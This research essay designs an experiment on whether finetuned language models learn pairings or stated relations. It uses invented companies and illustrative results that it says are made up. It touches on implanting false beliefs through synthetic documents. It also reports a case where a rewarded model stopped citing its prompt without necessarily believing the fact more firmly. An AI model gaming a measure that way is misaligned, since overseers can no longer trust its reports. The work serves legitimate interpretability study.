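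Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain what Tice and colleagues found, because models from other families wrote their documents. It is a more plausible explanation for the result with the spreadsheet stories, since Kimi-K2 wrote the narration and the researchers trained its successor, Kimi-K2.6. But they found the same result with GPT-4.1, so the visible hints in the narration are the more likely cause.

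## What experiment could separate the two kinds of learning in a model?

Either kind of learning could explain the good effect of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs. An experiment that better separates them would give a model only a pairing and a stated relation, and make the two disagree for half of the items. Heycke and Gawronski did this with people, using invented medicines. The illustrative design below adapts their experiment to a language model, using invented companies instead of medicines. All of its results are made up.

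### Writing the documents

The experimenter invents 240 companies and gives each one an outcome, such as fraud, floods, good harvests or full employment. A quarter of the companies cause something good, a quarter prevent something good, a quarter cause something bad and the rest prevent something bad. The model trains on 100 short documents about each company, in random order and mixed with ordinary web text.

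The documents for "causes" and "prevents" should differ only in that word. "Orvane causes fraud in the towns where it works" and "Orvane prevents fraud in the towns where it works" mention the company and the outcome equally often and equally far apart. Each outcome should also appear equally often with each verb. To keep the sound of a name from affecting the results, the experimenter trains several copies of the model with the names reassigned, so that Orvane prevents fraud in one copy and causes good harvests in another. Heycke and Gawronski rotated their medicines in the same way.

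It is harder to decide how a document should continue. If it adds that the mayor thanked Orvane, a learner of pairings can pick up a good opinion from "thanked" without using the verb. If it stops after "fraud", the training loss gives the model little reason to use the verb at all. One compromise is a neutral consequence. For example, companies that prevent things might file a green form each spring, and companies that cause things a yellow one. The verb then helps to predict the colour, at least until the model has memorised each company's form. (The colours should swap between copies, because green may have pleasant associations.)

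The experimenter also varies where the relation appears, with 80 companies in each condition:

| Place of the relation | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Same sentence | "Orvane prevents fraud" |
| Top of the document | "Each company below prevents the thing beside it", and further down "Orvane: fraud" |
| Separate document | One document lists "Orvane: fraud", and another explains that companies on this list prevent the things beside them |

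A model that learns pairings should rate Orvane about equally badly in all three conditions, while a model that learns claims should use the relation most when it is in the same sentence. Failing to use the relation when it is in a separate document would be weak evidence on its own, since models often can't combine facts from two documents without writing out their reasoning. The condition with the relation at the top resembles putting warnings on false documents, and those warnings mostly failed.

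### Reading the results

Before any finetuning, the experimenter puts the documents in the prompt and asks whether each company is good or bad. This checks that the model understands them. After finetuning, the model answers the same question without the documents. Suppose these are the rates of "good" answers when the relation was in the same sentence:

| The company | Document in the prompt | After finetuning |
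|---|---|---|
| Causes something good | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Prevents something good | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Causes something bad | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Prevents something bad | 0.95 | 0.36 |

In the multinomial model, R is the influence of the relation, C that of the co-occurrence when the relation doesn't decide the answer, and B the rate of guessing "good". After finetuning:

R = 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.2 (the bottom two rows agree: 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2)

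(1 − R)C = 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48, so C = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6

B = 0.16 / (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.5

The relation determines 20% of the answers, the co-occurrence determines 48%, and the rest are guesses. When the documents are in the prompt, the relation determines 90% of the answers and the co-occurrence determines none.

This would show that finetuning on documents the model could interpret correctly in its prompt gave it evaluations that mostly follow the pairing. A weak reaction to "prevents" couldn't explain the result, because the model rates companies that prevent bad things lower than those that prevent good things (36% versus 64%).

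It would not establish that the model had stored a link. Suppose that a model learns only claims, but stores "causes" in place of "prevents" for a share m of the companies. It then rates those companies like any others that cause the same thing:

p(good | prevents bad) = m × 0.16 + (1 − m) × 0.84 = 0.36, so m = 0.48 / 0.68 = 0.71

A model that learned only claims, but got the relation wrong for 71% of these companies, would produce exactly the same four rates. The difference could show up in the ratings of individual companies. If the model learned only claims, each company that prevents something bad should get "good" either about 16% or about 84% of the time, depending on which verb the model stored. If a link and a belief both influence every rating, most of these companies should get "good" about 36% of the time. Researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times and get a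 fresh answer each time, which they can't do with a person.

Unlike answers from a thousand people, a thousand answers from one model all come from a single training run, so the experimenter needs to train several copies separately to know how much R and C vary by chance. To compare two placements of the relation, the experimenter can fit the multinomial model once with a separate C for each placement and once with a shared C, as Heycke and Gawronski did to compare groups. If the fit is clearly worse with the shared C, then C differs between the placements.

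The result would also be weak evidence about how a model formed its opinion of a real company during pretraining, because pretraining text is far more varied and usually describes consequences.

### Indirect tests for models

"Is Orvane good or bad?" is a direct measure. The simplest indirect one uses word probabilities:

score = average ln p(good word | "Orvane is") − average ln p(bad word | "Orvane is")

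The experimenter subtracts the score before finetuning from the score after it. The words, such as "lovely" and "awful", have to be unrelated to the outcomes. Otherwise, training on documents about fraud could make "dishonest" more likely after "Orvane is" only because the word is related to fraud.

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed two other indirect tests and gave them to eight chatbots. GPT-4 looked unbiased by existing standards. When a question didn't include the information needed to answer it, such as which of two people didn't work hard enough, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it couldn't tell.

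In their word association test, a model divides a list of words between two labels. If it gives Julia three of seven wedding words and Ben six of seven office words, the score is:

bias = 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found biases for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Later studies found similar biases. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models showed no bias when asked directly but mostly put negative words beside "transgender". In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, the average score was 0.38, and larger models tended to score higher.

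In the other test, a model writes short profiles of Ben and Julia, then decides which of them should lead a workshop on management and which one on weddings. The decisions were biased too, though less strongly. When GPT-4 did both tests in one prompt, each extra point on the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 had just written out the associations when it made the decision, which weakens the evidence for a common cause. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time.

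The word association test looks like the Implicit Association Test (IAT) but works differently. In the IAT, researchers infer an association from how fast people sort words by assigned rules. A model taking the word association test is under no time pressure and is openly asked to choose a label for each word. Bai and colleagues caution against comparing the two tests directly.

If the test captured quick associations that careful thought overrides, reasoning before the answer should lower scores in general. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, by Apsel and Jones, found that it lowered only some of them. Reasoning reduced the average score for social stereotypes from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1. But reasoning made almost no difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash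 or Llama 3.3. It also had no reliable effect in any model on neutral verbs that usually appear alongside positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause". The reduction may therefore come from a learned rule against stereotyping that the model can apply when it reasons, and no such rule covers Orvane.

Bading's objection to the IAT would also apply to asking a model to divide pleasant and unpleasant words between Orvane and another company. The model could put "horrible" beside Orvane because fraud is horrible, without rating the company badly. A choice between the companies is better evidence if Orvane's skills are irrelevant to it. For example, a model acting for a school might have to choose between equal donations from Orvane and a company that prevents good harvests. If the job were instead to stop fraud, the model might choose Orvane for its experience.

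### Why conditioning in a conversation is a different test

*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested conditioning in 17 models without finetuning them. In 100 of its 300 tasks, four turns of a conversation pair a cue with a result, such as a certain tool with failure. After two unrelated turns, the cue returns, and another model judges whether the tested model's first response shows what the pairings should have taught. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, succeeded in 70% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 in 42%. Five doctoral students in computer science got every task right.

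The exchange takes about 500 tokens and stays in the prompt, and the weights never change. A model can use the record of the failures directly when it responds. The benchmark therefore can't show what a model retains in its weights from a pairing once the text is no longer in the prompt. The experiment with companies is meant to test that.

The tasks also don't include cases where a pairing and a relation favor different answers. Either kind of learning could lead a model to avoid a tool that kept failing. Low scores are ambiguous, since a model may register the failures and still judge the tool worth another try. The students' perfect scores suggest that people could work out the intended answers, so the benchmark may measure inference at least as much as any automatic process.

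### What finetuning leaves in the activations

Internal activity might seem a better indirect measure because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets a request. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 finetuned models with the originals. They ran each pair on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activity over the first few tokens at the network's middle layer.

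When they decoded this difference into words, it often revealed the subject of the finetuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the most likely word was "Culinary". When they amplified the difference and asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about baking cakes. An AI agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the finetuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the information identified it in 39% of cases, using 50 questions.

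Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring cakes. To test this, they replaced the relevant part of the finetuned model's activity with the original model's. All three models they tried then predicted the training documents less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the trace, but it also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well.

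The trace resembles an association in that the subject comes up regardless of what the documents claimed about it. But it isn't much like an implicit attitude, because it doesn't indicate whether cakes are good. It also isn't attached to any particular thing, since it appears in texts unrelated to cakes.

Such a trace would complicate the experiment with companies, because a model more inclined to write about fraud and floods might describe any company more negatively. Using equal numbers of good and bad outcomes should reduce this effect, and ratings of invented companies that never appeared in training would show how much remains.

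A probe could provide a more specific measure. Researchers would train it to distinguish good things from bad ones using the model's activity for things it already knows, then apply it to the activity at the word "Orvane". The good examples should include some associated with unpleasant subjects, such as firefighters and oncologists. Otherwise the probe might learn to detect unpleasant subjects, and would then classify Orvane as bad even if the model evaluated it as good.

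### Other explanations and their controls

The model may have failed to encode the relation, as seems to have happened when Zhang and colleagues trained models on plain statements about invented capitals. To control for this, the experimenter can ask about the relation alone, in several wordings, such as "Does Orvane cause fraud or prevent it?" The experimenter can then calculate C only for companies whose relation the model consistently gets right. If C disappears, the pairing mattered only where the relation was missing. As a further check, the experimenter can train another copy on indirect references, from which Zhang and colleagues' models learned relations better.

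A model may instead have the relation in its weights but not retrieve it when asked for a rating. Heycke and Gawronski tested a similar explanation, partial recall, in people. The control is to have the model write down what Orvane does about fraud before rating the company, which reminds it of the relation without adding information. If R rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the relation was already available. But the higher rating doesn't show that the model had stored a positive evaluation of Orvane, because once it has written "Orvane prevents fraud", it can work out a rating from those words, as it would from a document in its prompt.

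Rare wording could also distort the results. Few texts describe a company that prevents good harvests, and training generally changes a model more when the text is improbable. The verbs' connotations could matter too. Apsel and Jones note that "cause" is neutral in meaning but often appears with words such as "damage" and "illness". If this lowered the rates for both kinds of "causes" company by 0.05, the two estimates of R would be 0.15 and 0.25, and the multinomial model would fit less well. It would help to use several verbs for each relation and to match the sentences on the probability the original model assigns them.

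Invented verbs would be a stronger control. Before the main training, one copy of the model learns that "to dravel" means to cause, and another learns that it means to prevent. Both then train on identical documents stating that Orvane dravels fraud, so any reliable difference between their ratings of Orvane must come from the meaning of the verb. The experimenter would first have to check that both copies can use the verb with familiar companies.

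Finally, the model may be role-playing. It might treat the companies as fictional and answer as a character in the documents would. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether a model treats something as real by giving it the text "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The same test would work for Orvane, but it needs known fictional names for comparison, because finetuning on a single false fact made models worse at telling real things from invented ones. The experimenter should also ask for ratings from the model as an assistant, as a journalist and as a buyer spending a client's money. If C is large in only one role, the pairing has shaped that role more than the model's evaluations in general.

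None of these measures should be a training target. When Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for using a false fact without citing its prompt, the model cited the prompt less. They point out that it may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more firmly.

### Is the division sensible for a network?

Psychologists proposed links and propositions to explain behaviour because they couldn't inspect what people had stored. Researchers can inspect a model's weights, but they won't find a part labelled "link" or "proposition". The same weights may support both a correct answer about what Orvane does and a bad rating that doesn't reflect it. "Associative or propositional?" is a poor question if it means that the network must contain one kind of part or the other.

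Researchers would do better to ask whether they can change one effect without changing the other. Suppose that switching off a few attention heads reduces C from 0.6 to 0.1 but leaves R at 0.2, while resetting some early layers removes R but leaves C unchanged. The two effects would then depend at least partly on different mechanisms, and it would be reasonable to speak of two kinds of learning. If every intervention weakened both effects, a single process that stores relations imperfectly would be more likely. The researchers would also have to test the model on companies it had learned about before the experiment, to check that the interventions hadn't simply damaged it.

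Interventions on a network could show which processes underlie R and C much more directly than experiments on people can. But researchers would have to repeat the interventions across models and training methods, because where a model stores pairings can depend on how it was trained.

The answer could still fall between the two categories. A model might store that Orvane works against something without storing what it works against. That is more than a bare link but less than the belief that Orvane prevents fraud.
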